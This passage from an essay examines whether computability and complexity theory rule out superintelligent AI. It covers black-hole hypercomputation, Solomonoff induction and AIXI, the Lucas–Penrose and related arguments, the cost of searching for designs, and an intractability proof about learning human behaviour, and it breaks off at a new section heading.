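Nothing that falls through the outer horizon can come back, so the people who stayed behind would never learn the answer, and the successor would have to be the traveller. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* mentions the philosopher Mark Hogarth's more complicated arrangements, which would apparently settle every statement of arithmetic. No single halting oracle can do that.

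Several physical objections stand in the way:

- **Memory.** A program that never halts may keep using more memory. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* points out that the computer would need a tape that is actually infinite. With a fixed amount of memory, it could answer only questions that an ordinary program can also answer.
- **Energy.** Light falling towards the inner horizon gains energy without limit, which might destroy the observer. Etesi and Németi reply that the computer sends only one short signal. They also cite calculations that tidal forces would stretch a traveller by less than one part in 10⁵⁵, for a hole of 10 million solar masses that is a million years old. They acknowledge that the radiation needs more study.
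- **Predictability.** In these spacetimes, even a complete description of the world at one time leaves some later events undetermined. Under the physicist Roger Penrose's cosmic censorship hypothesis, nature does not allow this. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) concludes that the proposal clearly violates the hypothesis, which remains unproved.
- **Quantum effects.** The latest signals would be arbitrarily short, but time intervals below about 10⁻⁴³ seconds may have no physical meaning. Black holes are also expected to evaporate, as Etesi and Németi accept.

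Evaporation alone would defeat the device. By the standard formula, a black hole of 10 million solar masses lasts about 10⁸⁸ years. Even a computer that took one step every 10⁻⁴³ seconds would complete fewer than 10¹⁴⁰ steps before the hole evaporated. The current six-state Busy Beaver champion runs for far longer than that before halting, so the observer would receive no signal and wrongly conclude that the program runs forever. A device with any fixed time limit can only determine whether a program halts within that limit, which is a computable question.

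Etesi and Németi claim only that the device is consistent with classical general relativity, which leaves out quantum effects. Within that theory, their argument seriously challenges the modest thesis. An actual machine would depend on physics that nobody has worked out, and most of what physicists know about black holes counts against it.

### Printing the plan and recognising the device

If physics did allow such a device, an algorithmic search could still find out how to build it. No program could do what the device does, but the plan for building it is a finite text, so a program that lists all finite texts will eventually print it. Etesi and Németi specify the observer's path with a few numbers, such as energy and angular momentum. Any angular momentum within a certain range will do, so the plan doesn't have to state it to infinitely many decimal places. Computability theory therefore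 doesn't prevent an ordinary AI from inventing its non-computable successor.

The search would also have to recognise which plan works. Suppose someone builds a box that is meant to answer every halting question. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, although some programs take too long. Running a program cannot confirm that it never halts. A proof sometimes can, but no such proof exists in ZF for the 215-state machine.

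No finite series of tests can establish that the box is an oracle, because a program can store the right answers to any finite list of questions in a table. For halting questions, a program can store even less. Given 1,000 programs, it needs only the number that halt, which fits in 10 bits. It runs them all until that many have stopped, then answers "runs forever" for the rest.

That method could be extremely slow, so quick answers would be better evidence. But a box could also answer quickly by looking up stored answers. There are about 2.2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits, so a table with one bit per answer would take up about 275 gigabytes, which fits on a hard disk. A box with this table would pass every test that used programs of up to 40 bits, but could fail on longer ones.

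People might instead trust the box because they understood its physics, as they do with most instruments, but the theory would rest on a finite number of observations. Two theories that agree on every experiment so far could disagree about whether black holes evaporate, and the device would be an oracle under only one of them. Scientists could still have good reasons to trust the box, but they couldn't have a general test that always gives the right verdict.

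### An agent that expects only computable worlds

An AI might be unable even to consider that a black box is a halting oracle. The computer scientist Wei Dai described this problem in a 2005 message to a mailing list, *is induction unformalizable?* In his example, aliens offer to sell black boxes that answer one halting question per hour, and provide a free sample. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no errors. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the purchase. It gives zero probability to the existence of halting oracles, so it concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

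The AI in the story reasons by Solomonoff induction, which treats each program as a hypothesis about the source of the AI's data. A program of n bits gets a starting weight of 1/2ⁿ. The AI discards programs whose output disagrees with its observations and predicts from the weights of the rest. No program produces a world that contains a true halting oracle, so that hypothesis starts with zero weight, and no evidence can raise it.

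Dai pointed out that an AI whose hypotheses could use a halting oracle would still give zero probability to a device that solved the halting problem for oracle machines. He also considered weighting hypotheses by the length of their shortest description in set theory. But this would rule out a device that could determine the truth of every statement of set theory, which people would consider very unlikely but not impossible. He left open whether the fault lay in the formalism or in human intuition.

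Dai returned to the puzzle in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, and one reply there greatly weakens it. The box's answers are part of the AI's data, and a program can follow the rule "expect programs to behave as the box predicts". Suppose this rule is 100 bits longer than one that ignores the box and gives each answer a 50% chance of being right. The trusting rule starts with a weight 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller, but each confirmed answer doubles its relative weight. After 120 confirmed answers, it outweighs the other rule by about a million to one. The AI would then rely on the box in practice, and might well buy more.

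*polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a variant meant to avoid this reply. The aliens sell a sheet of paper with the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a program of random bits will halt. No program can predict these digits better than a coin flip. The argument is that however many digits people verify, Solomonoff induction will give the next one only a 50% chance of being correct. But the AI has already seen the sheet, so "the next digit will match the one on the paper" is also a short, computable rule. After 20 successful checks, the odds favoring this rule over one that gives each digit a 50% chance have grown by a factor of about a million.

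Dai's objection still applies to answers that no observation could confirm. If the box reports that the 215-state machine runs forever, the AI can predict that it will never see the machine halt, but it has no hypothesis under which the box is right about every program. This gap in the AI's beliefs matters less for its choices, unless its goals depend on facts it can never observe.

### How far ideal agents are from programs

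Solomonoff induction is itself non-computable, so no program could run the AI in Dai's story exactly. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, is also non-computable. It considers every environment that a program could approximate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Researchers use both as ideals for practical systems to approximate.

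In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine how uncomputable these ideal agents are. They argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit-computable, meaning that some program's successive outputs eventually settle on the agent's choices, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

Solomonoff induction meets this standard. To estimate the total weight of the programs whose output begins with a given string, we run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one when its output matches. The estimate only rises and approaches the right value, though we never know how close it is. The probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such weights, so its estimate can move up and down before it settles. A variant that leaves out programs that eventually stop printing is not limit-computable, because trial and error cannot determine in general which programs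 print forever.

AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit-computable either. One difficulty is that if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other, and the choice may never settle. The other is that the definition counts only futures in which the interaction never ends, so choosing an action requires determining which futures those are.

Leike and Hutter remove both difficulties. They define the value of an action step by step, so it no longer depends on the interaction lasting forever, and they accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. With a margin of 0.01, for example, an agent can keep its current choice until another action is clearly better, so near-ties no longer cause endless switching. The resulting agent is limit-computable. For some choices of the universal machine that defines its weights, it is at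 least as hard to compute as the halting problem. A program with a halting oracle could therefore act as this agent, but an ordinary program could only approach it by trial and error.

The non-computability comes from the agent having to weigh every possible environment at once, not from planning. If the agent knows its environment, and a program can compute the probabilities in it, a program can also compute near-best actions.

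It also disappears if the agent has a fixed lifetime. With finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many ways to behave over a set number of steps, and Leike and Hutter note that the best one can be written down in a finite number of bits. Some ordinary program therefore does exactly as well as AIXI over that lifetime. If that program were written as a table, 10 possible observations at each of 100 steps would require more than 10⁹⁹ entries, one for each series of observations after which the agent has to act. A much shorter program might behave the same way, but no single program can produce the best behaviour for lifetimes of every length.

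## Arguments that superintelligence needs something non-algorithmic

No program can be an ideal agent like AIXI, but an AI does not have to be ideal to be far more capable than people. Some writers make the stronger claim that no algorithm can reach superintelligence, or even human-level intelligence. If they are right, an algorithmic search for superintelligence would have nothing to find, even with better gates or more computation.

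### Wiedermann and the arithmetical hierarchy

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued that computability theory leaves little hope of superintelligence. His argument uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by how the phrases "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. These are its first two levels, where a program can carry out the test for any particular numbers:

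| Class | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | Is there an x that passes the test? | Does this program halt? |
| Π1 | Does every x pass the test? | Does this program run forever? |
| Σ2 | Is there an x such that every y passes the test with it? | Is there an input on which this program runs forever? |
| Π2 | For every x, is there a y that passes the test with it? | Does this program halt on every input? |

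In the Σ2 example, x is an input, y is a number of steps, and the test is whether the program is still running on input x after y steps. Adding a third phrase gives Σ3 and Π3. The levels continue without end, and each has questions harder than any at lower levels. A program with a halting oracle can decide every question in Σ1 and Π1. For a Σ2 question, it can confirm a "yes" by trying each x in turn, but if the answer is "no", the search may never end.

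Wiedermann connects Σ2 with human thought through the red-green Turing machine, a model of someone who keeps changing their mind. The machine never halts, and each of its states is either red or green. Its answer is "yes" if it eventually stays green. This condition has the form "there is a step such that, for every later step, the machine is green", and these machines recognise exactly the Σ2 questions. They can recognise programs that halt by the trial-and-error method that starts by guessing "runs forever". The machine stays red while it runs the program and turns green for good if the program stops.

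Wiedermann accepts that any particular mind is finite. He cites a physical estimate that a kilogram of matter in one litre can store at most about 10³¹ bits. But minds learn and species evolve, so he models their development as an endless series of finite machines, each keeping some of the previous machine's states. There may be no program that lists the series.

Such a series is equivalent to a Turing machine with advice, which is text supplied from outside. The advice can depend on how many symbols the machine has read but not on which symbols they were, whereas an oracle's answer depends on the specific question. The right advice would still let the machine solve the halting problem. For programs of n bits, the advice could be the program that runs longest before halting. Its running time would set a time limit for all the others, as a Busy Beaver champion's does.

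The argument against superintelligence then has four premises:

1. A mind that keeps interacting with the world and changing is equivalent to a Turing machine with advice.
2. Human-level intelligence can solve only problems in Σ2.
3. A superintelligence would solve problems that people cannot solve even in principle.
4. Growth in computing power cannot open up such problems, because the running times of Busy Beaver champions grow faster than any computable function.

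Wiedermann concludes that we should not expect AI to be superintelligent in this sense.

Wiedermann himself gives a reason to doubt the first premise. He notes that a Turing machine can model a bacterium, but this doesn't give the bacterium the power of a Turing machine. Similarly, evolution and experience may never provide non-computable advice, even if a model allows it. Wiedermann acknowledges that his proof establishes only that suitable advice exists, and that nobody knows a realistic way to obtain it systematically.

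The second premise sets a very high upper limit. Σ2 includes even the problems that a pocket calculator can solve. Wiedermann does not claim that people can solve everything in Σ2, and they seem to be far from doing so. Deciding which programs halt is a Σ1 problem, and people have not yet determined whether Antihydra, a program with only six states, halts. An AI could be far better than people at such problems without exceeding the same limit.

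The third premise makes superintelligence much harder to achieve than the usual definitions do. The classes of the hierarchy distinguish only between infinite families of questions, because a program can store the answers to any finite list. Someone who answered a yes-or-no question every second for 80 years would answer about 2.5 billion, and the correct answers would fit in about 316 megabytes. A program that got more of them right would outperform that person without solving a non-computable problem. A finite system therefore does not need to belong to a higher class to outperform people.

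Wiedermann concedes most of this. He expects future systems to solve the problems that people can solve in principle, but much faster and more reliably. Such a system could meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The fourth premise is true, but the limit it describes applies to people too, as Wiedermann says.

### Bringsjord's levels of computing power

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord also argued in 2012 from levels of computing power. Chalmers, replying to him and other critics, distinguishes two arguments. The main one concerns what an AI can create:

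1. Ordinary AI systems have at most the power of a Turing machine.
2. A system at that level cannot create a system above it.
3. An AI far more intelligent than people would be above it.
4. Therefore, ordinary AI can never lead to an AI far more intelligent than people.

Chalmers rejects the third premise because a system's computing level does not determine its intelligence. If people are at the level of Turing machines, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and that level covers an enormous range of intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of that range.

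The second premise is true only if the creator is limited to its own program and digital inputs and outputs. Chalmers argues that if nature contains non-computable processes, an AI that can observe and manipulate them might use them to build a more powerful machine.

Bringsjord's second argument would rule out even human-level AI:

1. Human minds process information in ways that no Turing machine can.
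2. AI systems have at most the power of a Turing machine.
3. The process by which people create AI is also one that a Turing machine could carry out.
4. Therefore, AI can never reach the level of human minds.

To illustrate the first premise, he suggests that people could be infinite-time Turing machines, which can continue computing after infinitely many steps. In one version of the argument, he points out only that the premises are consistent with one another, and concludes that human-level AI is not certain. This conclusion is modest because consistent premises can still be false.

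If the first premise is true, the other two become doubtful. Our brains would then contain natural processes that can do what no Turing machine can, and Chalmers sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use them in an artificial system. He adds that Bringsjord gives no argument for limiting the resources of AI's creators.

A defender could restrict the argument to software on ordinary computers. The second premise would then be true by definition and the third would be unnecessary, so the argument would depend on whether human minds can do things no Turing machine can. Even if they can, that would give people an advantage only on non-computable tasks. Someone who could tell whether any given program halts might still be worse than software at chess or chemistry.

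### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Bringsjord has defended the claim that minds exceed Turing machines with arguments from Gödel's theorem. The philosopher J. R. Lucas put forward the best-known argument of this kind in 1961, and Roger Penrose later developed it. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), which argues against the computational theory of mind, sets out a version that starts by supposing that some program fully captures human mathematical reasoning. The main steps are:

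1. Suppose a program M establishes exactly the truths of arithmetic that human mathematicians can establish.
2. If M never establishes a falsehood, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem supplies a true statement G that M cannot establish.
3. Human mathematicians can see that G is true.
4. Therefore, they can establish something that M cannot, which contradicts the first step.

A simpler version uses a construction like the one used against halting detectors. Suppose M lists programs that run forever and never makes a mistake, and a program d halts if and only if it finds itself on M's list. Then d cannot be on the list, so it runs forever. We have thus proved a fact about d that M never outputs.

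The usual objection is to the third step. Our reasoning about d relied on knowing that M makes no mistakes. Without that knowledge, we have shown only that if M makes no mistakes, d runs forever, and a program can prove that too. We may have good reasons to trust a short list of axioms, but a program that reproduced everything mathematicians can work out might be far too complicated for anyone to check. Human reasoning could therefore be equivalent to some M even if no human could show that M makes no mistakes. Reinhardt's theorem describes the same situation for idealised agents, which cannot know both their own code and their own truthfulness.

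Penrose replies that mathematicians can know that program M is sound without inspecting it. If they know that their own reasoning is sound, and they suppose that M captures it, they can infer that M is sound. But claiming to know one's own soundness causes trouble even for a reasoner who isn't a program. If Lucas asserted the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he would contradict himself. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. Nobody would conclude that the rest of us have a computing power that Lucas lacks. If he insisted that he could recognise every such truth about himself, he would become inconsistent.

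The argument also depends on mathematicians never being wrong. But intuition can be wrong, as Turing accepted, and a program that is allowed to make mistakes can also assert G, perhaps along with some falsehoods. Defenders usually answer that they mean an ideal mathematician whose errors have all been corrected, but the argument then compares programs with an imaginary reasoner instead of with people.

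Mathematicians prove theorems that no known general method would have found, and Wiedermann offers an explanation that doesn't require non-algorithmic powers. He suggests that they look for a proof that works for the theorem at hand, and perhaps for no other, and build it from results that others have already proved. This would also explain why several people sometimes solve a problem independently at about the same time, since the results they need have just become available.

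Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some aspect of cognition is non-computable. Mathematicians generally accept a proof that the halting problem is non-computable, but no such proof about cognition has won similar acceptance. Rapaport concludes only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI must fail, so practical or physical obstacles could still prevent it from succeeding.

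Penrose looks to quantum physics for the source of the mind's extra power. Quantum computers would not provide it, because a Turing machine can simulate them, although perhaps very slowly. Grabowska and Gunia (2024) discuss superintelligence together with hypercomputation, which is computation beyond Turing machines. They also see no clear path to superintelligence through quantum technologies alone.

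### Who chooses the first algorithm?

The LessWrong post *AI is not enough* starts from a different puzzle. An algorithm can solve a problem only if something has found the right algorithm to use. Its argument has five steps:

1. To solve a problem with an algorithm, something must first select the algorithm.
2. The selector is either another algorithm or something non-algorithmic.
3. If every selector is an algorithm, each one needs a selector of its own, and the chain never begins.
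4. Therefore, something non-algorithmic must select the first algorithm.
5. However far an AI improves itself, there is always a better starting design that no known algorithm can find, so further progress always relies on something non-algorithmic.

The first step assumes that a process cannot run until something has chosen it. Evolution is a counterexample, because random mutation and natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone choosing them for that purpose. One commenter on the post traces the rules in a computer back to its programmers' brains, then to culture and evolution, and finally to the laws of nature, which are also algorithmic as far as anyone knows. Another points out that the chain stops at people, whom nobody designed and who choose algorithms without any formal method.

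Evolution shows that a blind process can produce intelligence, but not that it is likely to. Chalmers discusses an objection by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and we would still find ourselves on one of them. Intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, which is some evidence against such extreme luck. Because of the objection, Chalmers gives the argument from evolution a secondary role and relies mainly on the possibility of emulating a brain. However, a single case of evolved intelligence is enough to answer the regress argument, provided that an algorithm could carry out evolution.

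The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth. One commenter imagines that the "Finger of God" implants intelligence in the first designer, which could then build a more intelligent one, and so on. Every step after the first would be algorithmic. Kleene's recursion theorem supports something close to the fifth step, since for some ways of scoring designs no single program can improve every design. But the theorem gives no reason to think that anything non-algorithmic would do better, and different programs may find different improvements.

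Another reply is that if people solve problems by non-algorithmic methods, something must have selected those methods, and by the same reasoning the chain of selection would have to start with something algorithmic. The post's author answers that it could start with something fundamentally indeterminate, as quantum mechanics hints. But if a random event can start the chain, no special kind of intelligence is needed, and a program attached to a random-number generator could start one too.

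Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". One commenter distinguishes a technique that provably accomplishes a task from any process that someone can describe and that sometimes finishes. Nobody has a technique that provably designs better AI. But a process in the looser sense might find one, and a program that combines a code generator with a theorem prover could even prove that the technique works. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search is an algorithm in this looser sense, and it found better coding agents without any guarantee that it would.

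The author also claims that no AI could invent the axioms of the natural numbers, such as "every number has a successor", because nothing weaker implies them. Commenters reply that the author confuses deriving axioms within a formal system with thinking them up. A computer whose hardware handles only 32 bits at a time can still calculate with much larger numbers, and a program with fixed rules can likewise write down new axioms. Deciding which axioms to believe is harder, but people have no infallible method for that either.

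The author concedes that the argument fails if the laws of nature are an algorithm that was simply there from the start, but rejects this possibility because the laws would then be arbitrary. The dispute is then about why the universe has the laws it does, and an AI developer can take those laws as given.

### Can mathematics model a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible even though the brain obeys the laws of physics. They consider it impossible ever to engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, though they are optimistic about AI for narrower tasks. In simplified form, their argument is:

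1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

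A complex system, in their sense, is one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and loses information when averaged over space and time. They count turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fluid, among the simplest examples. They argue that nobody could write the right program because nobody could construct the model. This argument does not require the mind to perform any non-computable task.

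Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects to the second premise. He argues that AI aims to reproduce what the brain does, which may not require reproducing the brain. He distinguishes simulation, which produces the same outputs from the same inputs, from emulation, which also follows the same procedure. For example, two programs can multiply numbers and get the same answers even though one uses long multiplication and the other uses repeated addition. Human abilities also vary, so an AGI would only have to fall within the human range, without copying any particular person. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject alternatives to emulation, but Rapaport thinks that whether intelligence needs a brain is still an open question.

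Rapaport also doubts that the third premise requires as much accuracy as Landgrebe and Smith suppose. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that people drive without it, and that the useful comparison is the total number of serious accidents. A self-driving car might introduce new kinds of accident and still be safer overall. People manage with incomplete models of the world, and a model has to leave things out to be usable.

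Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of "cannot" in the fourth premise. It could mean that no mathematical method for modelling complex systems is known, or that no such method is logically possible. The argument needs the second claim, but Landgrebe and Smith often support only the first, with phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model". They offer no proof comparable to the one for the halting problem. Rapaport also notes that specialists they cite on complex systems describe such systems as algorithmic.

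Landgrebe and Smith reply in advance that a suitable method would require discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and that Feynman and Heisenberg thought this impossible. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists can be wrong about the future of mathematics. A perpetual motion machine would violate well-established physical laws, whereas no known law rules out AGI.

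The closest Landgrebe and Smith come to a proof is their claim that the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially. A program that had to predict exactly what a particular person will say would fail for this reason. But an AI can give a sensible answer that no actual person would have given, just as a simulated atmosphere can depart from the real weather within weeks and still produce realistic storms.

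### Human-level AI and current systems

Wiedermann's argument allows human-level AI, which he finds it conceivable we will reach sooner or later. Bringsjord's main argument also allows it if people are no more powerful than Turing machines. His second argument and the Lucas–Penrose argument would rule out an AI that matches human minds in every respect, while Landgrebe and Smith's would rule out even far less capable systems. It is less clear whether the regress argument allows human-level AI. Its author expects intelligence to keep growing as people and machines interact, but also believes that some simple human inventions are beyond any AI.

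No test of current systems could refute the claim that minds exceed Turing machines, because any finite record of correct answers could come from either a computable or a non-computable source. But such tests can show whether people have an advantage in practice. The Lucas–Penrose argument relies on the kind of insight involved in deciding whether particular programs halt. In September 2026, researchers studying the six-state Busy Beaver, a problem that requires such decisions, credited AI solvers with much of that month's progress. If people have a non-computable ability, it did not keep them ahead of AI on those machines.

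Landgrebe and Smith made claims that are easier to test. According to Rapaport, they thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on many subjects, and their developers trained them on text without emulating a brain. The models still make mistakes, so Landgrebe and Smith could say that their standard has not been met. But people also misunderstand one another, so they fail this standard too, and it cannot separate human intelligence from AI.

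In 2024 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT and similar programs only appeared to remember, reason and plan. Since then, programs built on language models have revised their own code and proved new results that a proof checker accepted. This is strong evidence that useful reasoning does not require a predictive model of a human brain, though it does not settle whether the programs understand what they are doing. The comparison with a crow is harder to judge, because a crow also has to fly, find food and avoid predators, which a theorem-proving program does not.

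## Designs that a search could reach but not afford

If intelligence needs nothing non-algorithmic, a program that lists all programs will eventually print a superintelligent one. The cost of that search is a separate problem. Suppose a supercomputer could generate and test 10¹⁸ programs a second, which allows about one basic operation for each. It would need these times to go through every program of a given length:

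| Length | Number of programs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 weeks |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 200 bits | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10³⁴ years |
| 300 bits | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁶⁴ years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. 300 bits hold fewer than 38 characters of code. Better hardware barely helps, because every extra bit doubles the work. A trillion of these supercomputers would still need 40,000 years to search all the 140-bit programs.

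Yampolskiy points out in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that nobody knows the minimum size of a program that could start improving itself. Brute force might find it if it is very small, but on the figures above it would have to be shorter than about 100 bits, or a dozen characters. A program that short can do a lot in a language with a large built-in library, but someone has to write the library first.

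How long blind search takes depends on what fraction of designs are good enough, not on how many designs there are. If one in a million 1,000-bit programs were good enough, random sampling would find one after about a million tries. Nobody knows this fraction for highly capable AI.

### Keeping partial successes

A combination lock with ten wheels, each with ten digits, has 10 billion settings. But if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. In *Proving Darwin* (2012), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin described a model of evolution with a similar reduction in tries.

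An organism in his model is a program that prints a whole number and halts, and its fitness is that number. A mutation is another program, which takes the current organism and prints a new one. A mutation of k bits has probability 1/2ᵏ, so short mutations are more common. The new organism replaces the old one if it prints a larger number. Chaitin compared how many mutations it takes to reach roughly the fitness of the best N-bit program:

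| Method | Growth | N = 100 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2ᴺ | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Cumulative random mutation | between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1 million | 90,000 to 27 million |
| Directed design | N | 100 | 300 |

These figures leave out constant factors. Exhaustive search starts afresh each time, so each try has one chance in 2ᴺ of finding a particular N-bit program. The other methods build on the current organism by improving its approximation of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a program of random bits will halt.

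If the current organism prints t, we can run all programs of up to t bits for t steps each and add up the probabilities of those that halt. The total always underestimates omega. The mutation Mₖ sets a target 1/2ᵏ above this estimate and makes a new organism that prints the first number at which the estimate reaches the target.

Suppose omega is 0.7 and the estimate starts at 0. M₁ sets a target of 0.5, which the estimate eventually reaches. M₂ then sets a target of 0.75, which the estimate never reaches, so the new organism runs forever and we have to discard it. M₃ raises the estimate to at least 0.625. After we have tried all the mutations up to Mₙ, the estimate is within 1/2ᴺ of omega. Every program of up to N bits that ever halts must have halted by then, because one that halted later would push the total above omega. The organism therefore prints a number at least as large as the longest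 running time of any such program.

A designer who applies M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on in order needs only N mutations. In a random search, each one has to turn up by chance. Writing down k takes about log₂ k bits, so Mₖ turns up roughly once in k tries, or somewhat less often. Finding all N in order would take about 1 + 2 + … + N tries, or roughly N²/2, if each Mₖ turned up once in k tries. The lower frequency raises the total, but it stays below N³ for large N.

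The constant factors can be enormous. If the code that all these mutations share takes 50 bits, each wait is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as long. Cumulative mutation would still be faster than exhaustive search at N = 100, but not at N = 50.

The model also needs a halting oracle to discard organisms that never halt, like the one that M₂ produced. A time limit would make the process computable, but it would also discard slow organisms that would have printed larger numbers. Chaitin's growth rates are measured in mutations and exclude the time needed to run the organisms, so they don't show how much computation a real search would need.

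The lock and the model both show that a search can take exponentially fewer attempts if it can detect and keep partial successes. Automated searches for better coding agents use this advantage when they build on agents that already solve some tasks. The advantage disappears if every step towards a better design except the last looks like a failure, as with a lock that doesn't click.

### A proof that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

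Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of trying programs blindly. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is tractable if some program solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³.

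They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. She has to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of suitable ones in situation s, and n is the size of the situation. If 5 of 100 possible replies are suitable, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that. The theorem would therefore rule out even a weak imitation of human behaviour.

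The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which complexity theorists have shown to be intractable under standard assumptions. Each example is a string of n bits with a one-bit answer. Either some efficient program of size k or less always gives the right answer, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to determine which is true.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program were right 51% of the time, 40,000 tests would usually distinguish it from a coin flip. A program that beat chance would show that the first case holds. If repeated attempts produced no such program, the second case would almost certainly hold. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the assumptions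 are true. The main assumption is an unproved conjecture, similar to P ≠ NP, about what fast programs that use random numbers can do.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" of human cognition.

### Which distribution the proof covers

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample. The proof therefore establishes only that no fast method learns every such distribution. A method that learned human behaviour well might still fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, so it would not have to solve that problem.

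Guerzhoy points out that if the argument worked for human behaviour, it would work equally well for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics is the same whether the examples are human actions or photographs. But neural networks have learned to classify ImageNet. The argument would even imply that no program could learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Records of chess games contain almost no illegal moves, for example, and the photographs people respond to have regular structure. A learning method with a suitable inductive bias can exploit such patterns, as convolutional networks do with images. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because Dr Ingenia's conditions are idealised. Guerzhoy replies that this doesn't follow, because van Rooij and colleagues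 have not proved that learning from human data is always at least as hard as learning from an arbitrary distribution.

Finding unlearnable behaviour within the human data might repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, some of which, such as cryptographic hash functions, scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody expects a learner to work out the rule from examples. But people usually do long calculations on paper. If the data includes their working, the rule may be much easier to learn, and if it includes the program they were following, a learner could copy it. A learner could not predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random key, but no other person could either, so that failure would not separate AI from human intelligence.

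Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn, not that it is tractable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original proof. Later that year, his *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept such an event.

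This choice leaves out the possibility that the general problem is intractable but evolution had enough resources to solve one case of it. A problem can be both because intractability concerns how the computation required grows as problems get larger. Evolution also didn't learn from a record of human behaviour, so its success is not a direct counterexample to a theorem about such learning. But evolution is a physical process, and it reached human intelligence at least once.

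### Why one good solution may be easy to find

Guerzhoy compares the mistake in the proof to calling one puzzle hard because it belongs to a hard class. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), we must decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable meets every condition on a list. No known method is fast on all such lists. But if every condition involves only two variables, as in "Ann or Bob is coming", a choice for one variable often forces choices for others, and a program can solve even long lists quickly.

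The Busy Beaver contest is a more extreme example. No program can find the champion for every number of states, yet two people found the five-state champion with 1980s computers. Similarly, a developer needs only one good AI design and can copy it once it exists.

The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives further reasons why hard problems can often be solved with a practical amount of computation. Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while users often accept an approximate answer in a typical case. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list, is a standard hard problem, but researchers have found the exact shortest route for 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest by 2007.

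People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is poor at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. The same complexity results apply to brains, so those results give people no advantage over machines. The essay quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not fast solutions to every hard problem.

None of this proves that a far more capable design is easy to find. A specific problem can be as hard as the worst case, and people choose such problems when they make encryption keys. But a complexity theorem about a whole class of problems doesn't show whether AI design is that hard.

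### How much information a closed system can gain

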